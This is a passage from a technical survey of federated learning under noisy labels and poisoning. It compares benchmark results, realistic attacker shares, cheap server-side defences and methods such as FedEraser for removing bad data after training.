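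| Treatment of the three clients | Estimate if they resemble the others (correct: 2) | Estimate if they are unusual (correct: 2.9) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 3.53 |
| Exclude them | 2 | 2 |
| Halve their weight | 2.53 | 2.9 |
| Remove only their bad readings | 2 | 2.69 |

Excluding the three clients gives the right answer when all the clients are alike, though with some loss of precision, because it discards 2,100 good readings along with 900 bad ones. If the three differ from the rest, excluding them produces an excess loss of about 0.41, twice as much as doing nothing. Removing only the bad readings leaves an excess loss of about 0.02, which disappears if the server keeps the clients' original weights.

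Halving the weight happens to give exactly 2.9 because the bad readings err in the same direction as the unusual ones. If the bad readings had mean $-8$ instead, the three clients would average 1.1, and every weight would give an estimate between 1.1 and 2, so none would give 2.9. Changing a client's weight doesn't change the mixture of readings inside it. Even so, excluding noisy clients can reduce accuracy more than leaving them in, as the FedSIR results showed.

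If all of a client's data are bad, however, excluding the client loses nothing the model could have used, while a filter such as PROFL's keeps most of the bad samples.

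## Benchmarks with simulated and human labelling errors

Most of the comparisons so far come from the inventors of one of the methods, who chose the data, the kind of error and the settings. A benchmark runs many methods under the same conditions, so it can show whether a method's lead survives a change of dataset or labelling error. To show that a method restores lost performance, a benchmark also needs a run with correct labels. The share recovered is then

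$$\frac{\text{remedy on noisy labels}-\text{FedAvg on noisy labels}}{\text{FedAvg on correct labels}-\text{FedAvg on noisy labels}}.$$

### Simulated errors

Jiang and colleagues' benchmark, FNBench, compares eighteen methods on six datasets. Three have simulated errors (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the news articles of AG News), two have human errors, and one has labels taken from web pages. In most tests there are 100 clients, ten of which train in each round. The score is F1, which combines precision and recall, measured on correctly labelled test data and averaged over the last ten rounds and three runs.

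The simulated error rate rises evenly from zero at the first client to a maximum of 40% or 80% at the last, so the overall contamination fraction is about 20% or 40%. Symmetric errors spread over all the wrong classes, while pair flips always confuse a class with the same other class. In the mixed setting, half the clients have each kind. As in the earlier tests, a lower β makes the clients less alike. These are the CIFAR-10 scores at β = 0.5, in per cent:

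| Method | Symmetric, up to 40% | Symmetric, up to 80% | Pair flips, up to 40% | Mixed, up to 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 62.69 | 44.47 | 63.83 | 66.94 |
| Krum | 27.59 | 19.56 | 15.32 | 19.79 |
| Median | 63.40 | 47.52 | 64.21 | 65.37 |
| Co-teaching | 63.46 | 43.59 | 62.63 | 67.35 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 60.29 | 53.24 | 56.90 | 56.81 |
| FedNoRo | 71.33 | 57.34 | 72.39 | 72.33 |
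| FedELC | 71.55 | 57.67 | 72.81 | 72.99 |

Krum does worst because it keeps only one client's model in each round, and when data is uneven, that model was trained on too few examples of some classes. FedELC does best in all four columns, beating FedAvg by 9 points under pair flips and by 13 points under the heaviest symmetric errors. This lead can nearly disappear when clients' data is more similar. At β = 1.0 under mixed errors, FedELC scores 75.90 and FedAvg 75.54.

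*Tackling Noisy Clients in Federated Learning with End-to-end Label Correction* (Jiang, Xue and colleagues, 2024) introduced FedELC, an extension of FedNoRo. FedELC finds noisy clients in the same way as FedNoRo, then corrects their labels during training using adjustable label probabilities like those in masked optimisation. In the table, this correction adds less than a point to FedNoRo's score, so most of FedELC's lead over FedAvg comes from what it shares with FedNoRo.

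During local training, both methods add the logarithm of each class's share in the client's data to the model's score for that class. If 90% of a client's images are jackets, the adjustment already accounts for that, so training pushes the model less towards favouring jackets. This should help when clients have uneven mixes of classes, even if every label is correct.

FedELC's lead also depends on the dataset. On CIFAR-100 with β = 0.5 and pair flips, it scores 42.33, behind FedAvg at 43.43 and Co-teaching at 46.13. On AG News, it trails FedAvg under three of the four error patterns. FNBench's team includes inventors of both FedNoRo and FedELC, which may have helped those two methods. However, the team's earlier method, FedLSR, scores below 6% in every CIFAR-100 test with simulated errors.

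FNBench reports no scores for training on correct labels, so we can't say how much of the loss from labelling errors FedELC recovers. Its 9-point gain under pair flips would be 56% of the loss if FedAvg scored 80 on correct labels, and 34% if it scored 90.

*FedRG*, which shares an author with FNBench, has no such run either. It tests the same methods on ten clients with very unevenly split data (β = 0.1), each with 40% of its labels wrong. On CIFAR-10, across four error patterns, FedELC is 1.5 to 10.4 points more accurate than FedAvg, while FedNoRo ranges from 2.5 points less accurate to 9.2 points more accurate.

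### Human and web-derived labels

The human errors come from CIFAR-10-N and CIFAR-100-N, which *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021) created by having people relabel the training images of the two CIFAR datasets. FNBench uses the version of each with the highest error rate, about 40%. For CIFAR-10-N, this rate is partly artificial. *Logistic-Normal Likelihoods for Heteroscedastic Label Noise* (2023) explains that three people labelled each image, and that the "worst" version uses a wrong label whenever at least one of them made a mistake. A single annotator was wrong about 18% of the time, and a majority vote 9% of the time.

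If all images were equally difficult and the annotators erred independently, $1 - 0.82^3$, or 45%, of the images would have at least one wrong label among their three. The actual figure is 40%, so the mistakes cluster somewhat on difficult images. CIFAR-100-N has only one annotator per image, and its 40% error rate is ordinary for people choosing among a hundred classes.

These are FNBench's scores on CIFAR-10-N. In the last column, each client has images from at most five classes.

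| Method | Similar clients | β = 1.0 | β = 0.5 | At most five classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 88.38 | 83.42 | 72.96 | 64.10 |
| FedProx | 87.68 | 84.90 | 79.23 | 68.83 |
| Krum | 75.55 | 59.23 | 29.94 | 15.12 |
| Co-teaching | 84.38 | 76.56 | 59.71 | 63.75 |
| Symmetric cross-entropy | 83.53 | 75.04 | 60.44 | 59.56 |
| FedNoRo | 87.08 | 84.04 | 81.41 | 77.14 |
| FedELC | 87.58 | 84.31 | 82.30 | 78.10 |

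At the same overall error rate, the human labels do far less harm than the simulated ones. At β = 0.5, FedAvg scores 73 with human errors and 44 with symmetric errors of up to 80%. Part of the difference may come from how the errors are distributed across clients. In the simulation, some clients have almost 80% wrong labels, while each client's share of human errors depends on which images it receives. *Labeling Chaos to Learning Harmony* (2022) used the same human labels, spread randomly over clients, and noted that this leaves no clear group of clean clients. Even so, a score of 88 with 40% of labels wrong is surprisingly high, and a run with correct labels would have been an easy way to check it.

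How closely the ranking of methods under simulated errors matches the ranking under human errors depends on the simulation. A rank correlation is 1 when two rankings are identical and about 0 when they are unrelated. For all eighteen methods on CIFAR-10 at β = 0.5, the ranking under human errors has a correlation of 0.93 with the ranking under pair flips, 0.87 with the one under symmetric errors of up to 40%, and only 0.28 with the one under symmetric errors of up to 80%. That last simulation has the same overall error rate as the human labels, so matching the error rate does not prevent a simulation from being a poor guide to which method to use.

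FedELC and FedNoRo come first and second in all of these rankings, but the order below them changes. When human errors replace the heaviest symmetric errors, FedAvg rises from twelfth to sixth, Symmetric cross-entropy falls from fourth to ninth, and FedLSR falls from third to fifteenth.

Plain methods do even better on CIFAR-100-N, which has human labels. FedAvg beats FedELC by 1.3 points when clients have similar data and by 2.5 points at β = 0.5. FedELC wins only when each client has very few classes, by 53.1 to 44.2. Co-teaching beat FedAvg by almost 7 points on CIFAR-100 at β = 0.5 with mild symmetric errors, but it trails FedAvg by 2.6 points with human labels.

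The methods rank differently again on Clothing1M, where the labels come from the web and about 39% are wrong. The rank correlation with CIFAR-10-N is 0.20. RFL has the highest accuracy, 71.8%, but came fourteenth on CIFAR-10-N. It gives every client the average features of each class across all clients as extra guidance. FedELC reaches 71.6%, FedAvg 69.3% and Krum 67.3%.

The Clothing1M ranking is weaker evidence than the others because the methods perform so similarly. Training lasted 40 rounds with five of the 100 clients in each, so a client took part twice on average and about 13% probably never did. Jiang and colleagues also report the best accuracy at any point in training, so any later decline would not show.

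### Separating wrong labels from uneven clients

All four CIFAR-10-N columns use the same images with the same wrong labels, and only the division among clients changes. FedAvg's objective is the average loss over all the samples, so its minimum and the contamination bias are the same in every column. The fall in FedAvg's score from 88 to 64 must therefore come from how training proceeds when clients differ, mainly from drift.

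FedELC's advantage follows the same pattern. It is slightly behind FedAvg with similar clients, 9 points ahead at β = 0.5, and 14 points ahead when clients have at most five classes. FedProx, which limits drift but does not address wrong labels, achieves two thirds of FedELC's gain at β = 0.5. A good part of the apparent robustness to label errors is probably robustness to uneven clients.

Measuring the two effects separately requires runs with correct labels under each division of the data. *FedNoisy* (Liang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) provides these for FedAvg. The benchmark trains ten clients on CIFAR-10 for 500 rounds and, in the tests below, changes labels before dividing the data. Accuracies are in per cent.

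| Labels | Similar clients | Very uneven clients (β = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 90.8 | 78.7 |
| 40% wrong, symmetric | 65.1 | 30.4 |
| 40% wrong, pair flips | 57.9 | 42.0 |

Uneven clients alone cause a loss of 12 points and symmetric label errors alone cause a loss of 26, but together they cause a loss of 60. Even with only 10% of labels wrong, FedAvg loses 18 points when clients are very uneven, compared with 5 when they are similar.

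In centralised training, pair flips usually do more harm than symmetric errors. The same is true in federated learning when clients have similar data, but symmetric errors do more harm when the data are uneven. Liang and colleagues suspect that class imbalance is the cause. If a client has 5,000 images from three classes and 40% of its labels change at random, each of the seven classes it lacks gets about 220 images, all wrongly labelled. Pair flips can create false examples of at most three missing classes.

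Liang and colleagues sort the remedies into accuracy tiers, which are too coarse for calculating a recovered share. They place FedNoRo in the top tier on Clothing1M but find that it does worse than the plain baseline on CIFAR-10 and the MNIST digits. FNBench, however, ranks it near the top on CIFAR-10. One likely reason for the difference is that all clients in Liang and colleagues' simulated tests have similar error rates, so FedNoRo has no clean group to find, while the first clients in FNBench's simulations have almost no errors. Liang and colleagues recommend noise-tolerant losses such as symmetric cross-entropy as baselines because they give good accuracy with little extra computation.

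### Memorisation and collapsed representations

Memorisation is one of two explanations that Jiang and colleagues consider for the damage. In centralised training, it begins after an early clean phase, so test accuracy rises and then falls. Small-loss selection relies on the clean phase.

FNBench's accuracy curves show the phase when clients have similar data and the same error rate. The phase disappears when error rates differ between clients, even if their data are otherwise similar. Jiang and colleagues conclude that memorisation alone cannot explain the damage from wrong labels in federated learning. Their observation also raises a concern about timing, because several methods in the benchmark warm up for the first fifth of training before they start to correct or select samples. FedRG adds that a warm-up on wrong labels may already distort the network's features and so weaken any later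 filter.

However, losses may still carry information about individual samples even if the global model's accuracy doesn't rise and then fall. FedNoRo and FedELC use losses after a warm-up and do well in settings where error rates differ between clients. The losses only need to be informative enough to compare whole clients, which is easier than judging each sample.

Training length also matters. FNBench's CIFAR tests use each sample about 60 times on average (120 rounds, with a tenth of the clients in each round and five passes per client). Liang and colleagues use each sample 2,500 times, which gives the model far more opportunity to memorise wrong labels and may partly explain their lower scores with similar clients.

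The other explanation is dimensional collapse, in which the network's representations of images occupy fewer dimensions. A representation is the list of numbers by which the network describes an image before it chooses a class. Jiang and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of these numbers over the test images and extracted its singular values, each of which measures the spread along one independent direction. Higher error rates made the values smaller, with a clear drop among the twenty largest, so the network had fewer independent features with which to tell classes apart.

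To counteract it, they add a penalty to each client's loss,

$$\mathcal L_{\text{SVD}} = \frac{1}{d^2}\,\|K\|_F^2,$$

where $K$ is the correlation matrix of the $d$ features in a batch and $\|K\|_F^2$ is the sum of its squared entries. With two features whose correlation is $r$, the singular values of $K$ are $1+|r|$ and $1-|r|$, and the penalty is $(1+r^2)/2$. Two features that repeat each other have values of 2 and 0 and a penalty of 1. If they are uncorrelated, both values are 1 and the penalty falls to 0.5.

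On CIFAR-10 at β = 1.0 with symmetric errors of up to 40%, the penalty raised FedAvg's score from 73.4 to 75.7 and Co-teaching's from 72.9 to 77.8. Both then outperformed FedELC, which scored 74.2 with or without the penalty. Almost every other method also gained, often by one or two points.

This is decent evidence that the penalty helps, but weaker evidence that collapse causes the damage. The penalty comes from FedDecorr, a method designed for clients with uneven data but no label errors, so it might raise scores just as much when all labels are correct. Jiang and colleagues trained a model on correct labels to compare its singular values, but they don't report its score or test the penalty on it.

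### Medical images with a clean reference

Unlike FNBench, the benchmark in *Federated Medical Image Segmentation under Real-World Label Noise* (Bujotzek, Bounias and colleagues, 2026) includes runs on correct labels. It tests methods that outline structures such as tumours in medical images. The six datasets cover lung CT scans, photographs of the retina, prostate tissue under the microscope, CT scans of mouse tumours and two collections of MR scans. Each dataset is divided among three to five clients.

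In five datasets, several experts outlined the same images. The clean label combines their outlines, and the noisy label is one randomly chosen expert's outline. In MMIA, a breast MR dataset, an expert drew the clean labels and software produced the noisy ones. The errors include disputed contours, missed or extra structures, and confused classes.

Every method runs in four scenarios: all labels clean, all labels noisy, some clients entirely noisy, and half of the samples noisy at every client. The main measure is the Dice score, which is twice the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their combined size, as a percentage, so 100 means a perfect match.

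FedSelect ranks first overall. During training, it learns which samples and clients are useful from their effect on a small held-out part of each client's data. It needs no outside clean data, but the held-out labels may also be wrong. With the benchmark's settings, it trains on 75% of the samples, so if half of all samples are noisy, at least a third of the ones it keeps will be noisy.

The table shows how much of FedAvg's loss FedSelect recovers when all labels are noisy.

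| Dataset | FedAvg, clean | FedAvg, noisy | FedSelect, noisy | Share recovered | FedSelect, clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung CT (LIDC) | 56.4 | 49.5 | 50.3 | 12% | 57.1 |
| Retina (RIGA) | 93.2 | 86.1 | 86.2 | 1% | 93.1 |
| Prostate tissue (GleasonHD) | 32.1 | 30.6 | 30.9 | 20% | 37.4 |
| Mouse tumours (MouseT) | 92.5 | 90.5 | 90.7 | 10% | 92.5 |
| MR scans (MMIS) | 81.2 | 74.8 | 76.7 | 30% | 84.3 |
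| Breast MR (MMIA) | 68.3 | 63.1 | 67.8 | 90% | 68.0 |
| Mean | 70.6 | 65.8 | 67.1 | 27% | 72.1 |

On average, FedSelect recovers about a quarter of the loss, but MMIA accounts for more than half of that gain. Without MMIA, the average recovery is 14%.

The last column shows that FedSelect also beats FedAvg when every label is clean, by 1.4 points on average, compared with 1.3 points when every label is noisy. Noisy labels therefore hurt FedSelect about as much as they hurt FedAvg. Outside MMIA, FedSelect seems to be a slightly better way to train in general rather than a remedy for label errors.

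How the errors are distributed across clients matters more than the choice of method. With half of every client's samples noisy, FedAvg lost less than a point on every dataset except MMIA. Concentrating the errors in whole clients did more harm, even with fewer noisy samples. On the lung scans, FedAvg scored 56.7 when half of every client's samples were noisy, but 52.6 when only 29% of all samples were noisy and two clients held all of them. This agrees with the theoretical result of Farhadkhani and colleagues that wholly bad clients are worse when data are heterogeneous.

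The performance of other methods varies just as much by dataset. FedCorr has the best Dice scores on prostate tissue in all four scenarios, but it scores about 12 points below FedAvg on the retina images when all labels are noisy. IOP-FL, which gives each client a personalised model, recovers all the performance that FedAvg loses on MMIA, but does worse than FedAvg on prostate tissue and mouse tumours.

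Few of the gains are statistically significant. FedSelect's gain in Dice over FedAvg is not significant in any of the four scenarios, though its gain in finding the right number of separate structures is significant in all of them. IOP-FL's Dice gains are significant whenever some labels are noisy, but they average less than one point per image. Bujotzek and colleagues also tuned each special method's settings on validation scores, which gave these methods an advantage over FedAvg because it has no such settings.

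FedSelect's large recovery on MMIA, a gain of 4.7 points, needs to be repeated before anyone relies on it. FedCorr scored 60.8 on this dataset with clean labels and 65.4 with noisy ones, and FedAvg did slightly worse with half of the labels noisy than with all of them noisy. Wrong labels are unlikely to have improved either model, so scores on MMIA may vary between training runs by several points, as much as FedSelect gained.

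## Attacks at realistic scale and evidence from deployed systems

In most of the benchmarks above, 20% to 40% of all labels were wrong, which is plausible for careless annotators. Research on deliberate attacks has often assumed that attackers control a similar share of clients, which is much less plausible. *Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) estimated how many clients an attacker could realistically control and measured the damage at that scale. Two of its four authors worked at Google.

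### How many clients an attacker can control

Earlier papers on attacks assumed control of up to 25% of clients. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so 25% would be 250 million phones. To alter the updates that phones send, an attacker must buy phones and remove their protections, rent a network of hacked phones, or build such a network. Buying 250 million phones at about $25 each would cost more than $6 billion. The attacker must then evade malware scanners and keep up with changes to the app. Shejwalkar and colleagues add that anyone with this much access could instead use it to steal passwords or commit bank fraud.

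"Back to the Drawing Board" (Shejwalkar et al., 2022) concludes that an attacker could alter the updates of at most about 0.01% of clients. Altering updates is called model poisoning, and the compromised clients are called Byzantine. Data poisoning doesn't require breaking into devices, so the paper allows up to 0.1% of clients for it. Among a billion phones, the limits are 100,000 for model poisoning and one million for data poisoning.

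Both limits are expert judgements based on surveys and a Google workshop, not on counts of hacked phones. They also assume the provider keeps fake clients out, which can be difficult. The paper cites a news report that Facebook shut down 5.4 billion fake accounts in 2019.

The limits are also based entirely on the cost of an attack. Accidental contamination, such as from a preprocessing bug, has no such cost, so the 0.1% limit doesn't apply to it.

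### Accuracy lost under plain averaging

Shejwalkar and colleagues simulated three systems. They split the FEMNIST characters among 34,000 clients, CIFAR-10 among 1,000, and Purchase, a set of shopping records, among 5,000. The server chose 25 or 50 clients per round. Data poisoners flipped labels and padded their datasets with noisy copies. On FEMNIST, each had 20,000 samples, while an honest client had about 20. These are the accuracies in per cent with plain averaging:

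| Dataset | No attack | 0.1% of clients poison data | 0.01% of clients alter updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

These figures come from the paper's introduction. In its results section, the drop on FEMNIST from data poisoning is about 5 points instead of 2, and the drop from altered updates is about 2 instead of 10. Training still works under both sets of figures, although earlier papers had claimed that a single bad client could stop plain averaging from converging. The figures are too inconsistent to show which kind of attack does more harm.

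The measure is also lenient because it uses the best accuracy the model reached in any round, so a model that learned well and then collapsed would show little drop in accuracy. This matters most for altered updates, because a single huge update can ruin a plain average in one round. The CIFAR-10 figure for altered updates needs particular caution, since 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

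The small share of attackers protects the model from data poisoning, although the paper attributes the robustness to the random choice of clients. With 34 attackers among 34,000 clients, a round of 50 includes at least one attacker only about 5% of the time. But a single attacker makes up 2% of a round, so the attackers' average share over many rounds is still 0.1%. In the paper's own tests, changing the number of clients per round also had no noticeable effect on data poisoning.

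### Two cheap defences

The first defence limits the length of each update. The server shortens any update that exceeds the limit but keeps its direction. In the earlier five-client example, the clean updates averaged (2, 1.5) and the client with bad labels sent (12, 0). With a limit of 6.5, the server shortens that update to (6.5, 0) and leaves the others unchanged, including the (2, 6) from the hospital with unusual patients. The average is then (2.9, 1.2), which is about 0.95 from the clean average. Plain averaging was off by 2.0, and the four robust rules were off by 1.3 to 1.5.

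Shejwalkar and colleagues found that this length limit, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean each kept accuracy losses to at most one point at their realistic shares of attackers. In most settings, the loss stayed below one point even with 1% attackers. Without an attack, the length limit did not reduce accuracy on CIFAR-10, whereas Krum reached only 46.9%. The limit also requires much less computation than Multi-Krum, which compares every pair of updates, or about 12.5 million pairs in a round with 5,000 clients.

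The second defence is a cap on how much data one client can contribute. Without a cap, FedAvg gives a client with 100 times the average amount of data the weight of 100 average clients. If 0.1% of clients each train on that much bad data, they supply about 9% of the training set. A cap at the average would reduce that to 0.1%. The paper calls such a cap highly effective against data poisoning. It also describes the loss under plain averaging as negligible in one place, even with poisoned datasets up to 100 times the average size, but as dependent on the dataset in another.

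### Why a small consortium is more vulnerable

The bias formula explains why phones and consortia give different results. In the running example, the bad readings are 10 higher than the clean ones, so the minimum shifts by $10\varepsilon$ and the excess loss is $50\varepsilon^2$. Every client has the same amount of data unless the table lists different amounts.

| System | Contamination fraction | Shift of the minimum | Excess loss |
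|---|---|---|---|
| A million phones, 0.1% of them bad | 0.1% | 0.01 | 0.00005 |
| The same, but each bad phone has 100 times as much data | 9.1% | 0.91 | 0.41 |
| Fifty banks, one bad | 2% | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Ten hospitals, one bad | 10% | 1 | 0.5 |
| Five hospitals, one bad | 20% | 2 | 2 |

One bad hospital in ten shifts the minimum 100 times as far as one bad phone in a thousand, and the excess loss is 10,000 times as large. When $f$ of $n$ clients are wholly bad, the error that no method can rule out is proportional to $f/(n-f)$, so it is about 110 times as large for the hospitals as for the phones.

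Shejwalkar and colleagues also simulated a consortium of 50 organisations, each collecting data from many users. Some users submitted poisoned data, either evenly across the organisations or all to a few. The effect on accuracy was negligible even with plain averaging, because the good data far outweighed the bad. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider altered updates unlikely in consortia, because the members are bound by contracts and use professionally maintained software.

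That argument is reasonable for malicious participants, but a hospital with a faulty scanner or a wrong labelling rule breaks no contract. A test with 50 organisations is also weak evidence about a group of ten hospitals in which one has mislabelled everything. The medical segmentation benchmark is a closer match, with three to five clients per dataset, and concentrated errors did more harm than scattered ones in that benchmark.

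Even among millions of phones, a tiny overall share of bad data can be a large share of the data on one subject. Suppose 1,000 phones in a million belong to attackers, and only 1,000 honest users ever type a certain phrase. If the attackers submit the phrase as often as the honest users do, but with a false continuation, half of the training data for it is bad. Overall accuracy, the only outcome Shejwalkar and colleagues measured, would hardly change.

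### Studies that assume more attackers

Later studies seem to disagree about how serious poisoning is, but they assume very different shares of attackers. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a replication, although it shares two authors with the earlier paper. The researchers trained a language model on posts from the programming site Stack Overflow, with about 340,000 users as clients and 50 chosen per round. When 20% of clients sent altered updates, the model trained with plain averaging performed clearly worse. Below 2%, its performance did not drop, though the paper elsewhere gives 5% as the safe level.

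This result is more reassuring than the earlier one, in which 0.01% of clients were enough to do some harm. Chance in the selection of clients can't explain it, because when 2% of clients are attackers, more than 60% of rounds include at least one. The server used Adam, an optimiser that rescales its steps, which may have reduced the effect of the largest updates.

Khan and colleagues also reviewed 50 papers on defences. Only 24% of these tested a system with many devices, and about 30% used only the MNIST digits. MNIST makes defences look good. With 20% attackers, the trimmed mean lost less than one point on MNIST but up to 50 points on CIFAR-10.

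In *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) treat 1% to 10% of clients being malicious as realistic, ten to a hundred times the earlier limit for data poisoning. They object that many tests guarantee attackers a place in every round. If the server picks ten of 100 clients at random, an attacker must control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four places.

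Their own tests cover only backdoors, with random selection, uneven data, slow devices and dropped connections. Under these conditions, attacks that had worked almost everywhere became erratic. Several mostly failed on tables of records but still worked on images and text. One succeeded on Purchase data at a particular share of attackers, but ordinary accuracy also collapsed, which an operator would notice. An attack aimed at rare inputs stayed effective on Texas100, a set of hospital records, as the rare-phrase example would suggest.

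The highest shares of attackers appear in *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 15 attacks and 17 defences in which every client takes part in every round. One test used 5, 10 or 24 attackers among 50 clients (10%, 20% or 48%). The table below gives average CIFAR-10 results from the main comparison, in per cent. The targeted attacks are label flipping towards a chosen class and several kinds of backdoor. FLTrust gives more weight to updates whose direction is closer to that of an update the server computes on a small clean dataset. FLAME discards updates with unusual directions, shortens the rest and adds noise.

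| Defence | Accuracy, altered updates | Accuracy, targeted attacks | Success rate of targeted attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 57.2 | 64.2 | 57.9 |
| Length limit | 65.4 | 70.8 | 54.5 |
| Median | 68.8 | 73.7 | 54.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 64.6 | 68.0 | 8.6 |
| FLTrust | 72.0 | 71.3 | 46.3 |
| FLAME | 67.4 | 67.8 | 17.9 |

The length limit raises accuracy by 8 points under altered updates but barely reduces the success of targeted attacks. So the claim that defences that need little computation are enough holds for overall accuracy with few attackers, but not for backdoors with many. FLTrust does best against altered updates, which is further evidence that trusted data helps. When the share of attackers on MNIST rose from 10% to 48%, FLTrust's accuracy under altered updates fell by about 1 point and Krum's by about 35.

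Zhang and colleagues do agree with the earlier study that flipped labels have little effect on overall accuracy. Averaged over all the defences, CIFAR-10 accuracy was 70.1% with flipped labels and 71.2% without an attack. But the flips targeted a chosen class, so overall accuracy may hide greater damage to one class.

### Evidence from deployed systems

All four studies are simulations. Shejwalkar and colleagues note that real deployments keep their data private, so researchers use public datasets instead. The software that companies use is easier to examine. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, eight of which support real deployments. All eight offer FedAvg, and six list no defence against poisoning. Operators can add their own checks, so users of those six platforms may still have protection. But Shejwalkar and colleagues reported that plain averaging was the only aggregation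 rule in practical use at the time.

Trouble from contamination might go unnoticed in practice, so it may not be as rare as it seems. If a service could reach 85% accuracy but contamination holds it at 80%, its operator has no benchmark to reveal the five-point loss and may assume that 80% is the best possible result. Mislabelled data can go unnoticed in the same way.

To find out whether a filter helps, an operator would have to train the model with and without it and test both versions on the same verified data. The operator would also need to break down the results by client, which only 4% of the papers that Khan and colleagues reviewed did.

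### Clients that skip the filter

A sample filter can clean only the data of clients that run it honestly, and a hostile client has the most reason to skip it. Suppose each of the ten clients in the running example has 90 clean readings and 10 bad ones. If nine clients remove their bad readings and one skips the filter, 10 of the remaining 910 readings are bad, and the minimum shifts by 0.11 instead of 1. But if one client holds all 100 bad readings and skips the filter, the shift is still 1.

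Phone makers offer a partial remedy called device attestation, which lets a server check that a phone's software is genuine. Shejwalkar and colleagues mention Android's SafetyNet as an example. Attestation makes it harder to disable the filter or alter an update, but it can't verify the data, so a phone still passes the check if its user types false text into the genuine app. In a consortium, the members could agree by contract to run the filter and let an auditor rerun it at each site.

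The server can apply some checks without relying on the client's honesty. It can shorten long updates, cap each client's weight regardless of how much data the client reports, and compare updates with one computed from trusted data. Chen and colleagues also recommend watching for unstable accuracy and unexplained losses during training. None of these checks can identify individual bad samples. A length limit doesn't affect a hospital with mislabelled data if its update has an ordinary length, and under secure aggregation the server can't measure the length of a single update.

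Attackers who know how a filter works can reduce its benefit. Khan and colleagues tested this with FLDetector, which flags clients whose updates differ from what their past behaviour predicts. It missed some of the informed attackers in all but one setting, and on FEMNIST it missed all of them. In other settings it also removed honest clients. A sample filter is at least as exposed, because every client's device holds a copy of it. Sever's guarantee for centralised data holds even against attackers who know the filter, but it does not extend to PROFL.

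## Removing bad data after the model has been trained

Bad samples are often discovered only after training, for example when a hospital finds a fault in its labelling software or a server has received enough updates to identify an attacker. Deleting the samples changes the objective but leaves the model unchanged. In the running example, the model has settled at 3, while the new optimum, the mean of the remaining readings, is 2. Each further gradient step with $\eta = 0.1$ multiplies the distance to 2 by 0.9, so 50 steps shrink it from 1 to about 0.005.

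### When continued training is enough

Strong convexity guarantees this return. A strongly convex loss has only one minimum, and with a small enough step size $\eta$, each full gradient step multiplies the distance to it by at most $1-\eta\mu$, where $\mu$ is the lowest curvature. Training therefore converges to the same minimum from any starting point.

The return can still be slow. In the earlier example of a feature that only one patient in a hundred has, the curvature along that feature's weight is 0.01, so each step removes 0.1% of the remaining shift. Fifty steps would leave 95% of the original shift, and reducing it to 0.5% would take about 5,300 steps. Because low curvature also makes the shift larger, the largest errors can take the longest to disappear.

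The guarantee fails if the curvature is zero. Suppose a model predicts $w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, and $x_2$ is a mark that appears only in bad samples. Once those samples are deleted, $x_2$ is always 0 in the training data, so the gradient for $w_2$ is zero and $w_2$ keeps its value from training on the bad samples. A model retrained from $w_2 = 0$ would never respond to the mark. Both models fit the clean data equally well, so further training on that data does not turn the first into the second.

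Deep networks have many such flat directions, as well as many separate minima. If a network has memorised a wrong label but also fits the clean samples well, the clean gradients are close to zero and barely change its weights. A backdoor behaves like the mark in the example, because the clean data contain no marked images that could correct it.

### Retraining as the reference

Methods for removing bad data are usually compared with a new model trained from scratch on the remaining data. Unlearning methods aim for the same result with less computation. Retraining carries nothing over from the deleted samples, but any bad samples that nobody has identified stay in the training data. If the clients in the running example find 80 of their 100 bad readings, retraining leads to 2.22. Schoepf and Foster (2024) point out in *Potion* that poison left in the training data can bring a backdoor back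 in the retrained model.

Retraining also can't recover the information in patient data from a hospital that the server has dropped, and neither can an unlearning method that perfectly matches the result of retraining.

Retraining takes as many rounds as the original training. In *FedRecover*, Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022) used 1,000 or 2,000 rounds for each, depending on the dataset, and every remaining client took part in every round of retraining. Going back to a saved copy of the model would take less computation, but they note that the server may not know when the attack began. With mislabelled data, the contamination has often been present since the first round.

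### FedEraser

*Federated Unlearning* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2020) introduced FedEraser, which erases a client from a trained model by reusing updates saved during the first training run. The server saves every client's update at regular intervals, such as every second round.

1. It returns to the initial model and applies the remaining clients' first stored updates. These need no correction, because the erased client had not yet influenced the model.
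2. For each later stored round, the remaining clients train briefly on the current rebuilt model, with half as many local passes as before.
3. The server keeps the direction of each client's new update but gives it the length of the stored one.
4. It averages these corrected updates, applies the result, and moves on to the next stored round.

If $U$ is the stored update and $\hat U$ the new one, step 3 computes

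$$\tilde U = \|U\|\,\frac{\hat U}{\|\hat U\|}.$$

For example, if the stored update is (3, 4), with length 5, and the new one is (1, 0), the server uses (5, 0). Storing updates every second round halves the number of rounds to rebuild, and the shorter local training halves the work in each, so rebuilding should be about four times as fast as retraining.

The stored lengths can be wrong even when the new directions are right. Suppose one of the ten clients in the running example held all the bad readings. The original training ends with the model at 3, where the honest clients still have a gradient of 1, so their stored updates have length 0.1. When the rebuilt model gets close to 2, it still takes steps of about that length, so it jumps back and forth across 2 instead of settling there. The remaining error here is at most about 0.1, much less than the original shift of 1.

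Liu and colleagues tested FedEraser with 20 clients on four datasets. Its accuracy differed from that of retraining by an average of 0.61 percentage points, and it was 3.4 to 4.8 times as fast. On CIFAR-10 it reached 56.2% accuracy, compared with 40.8% for adding up the stored updates without correcting their direction. Storing fewer rounds saved more time, but the rebuilt model then fitted the erased client's data better, which suggests that some of that client's influence remained.

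Liu and colleagues tested FedEraser by erasing clients whose data was ordinary, so their experiments don't show whether it repairs damage from bad samples. To check whether the erased data still influenced the model, they used membership inference, in which an attacker guesses from a model's outputs whether a sample was in its training data. On CIFAR-10, the attack's F1 score fell from 0.95 on the original model to 0.63 on the rebuilt one, close to its score on the retrained model.

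### FedRecover

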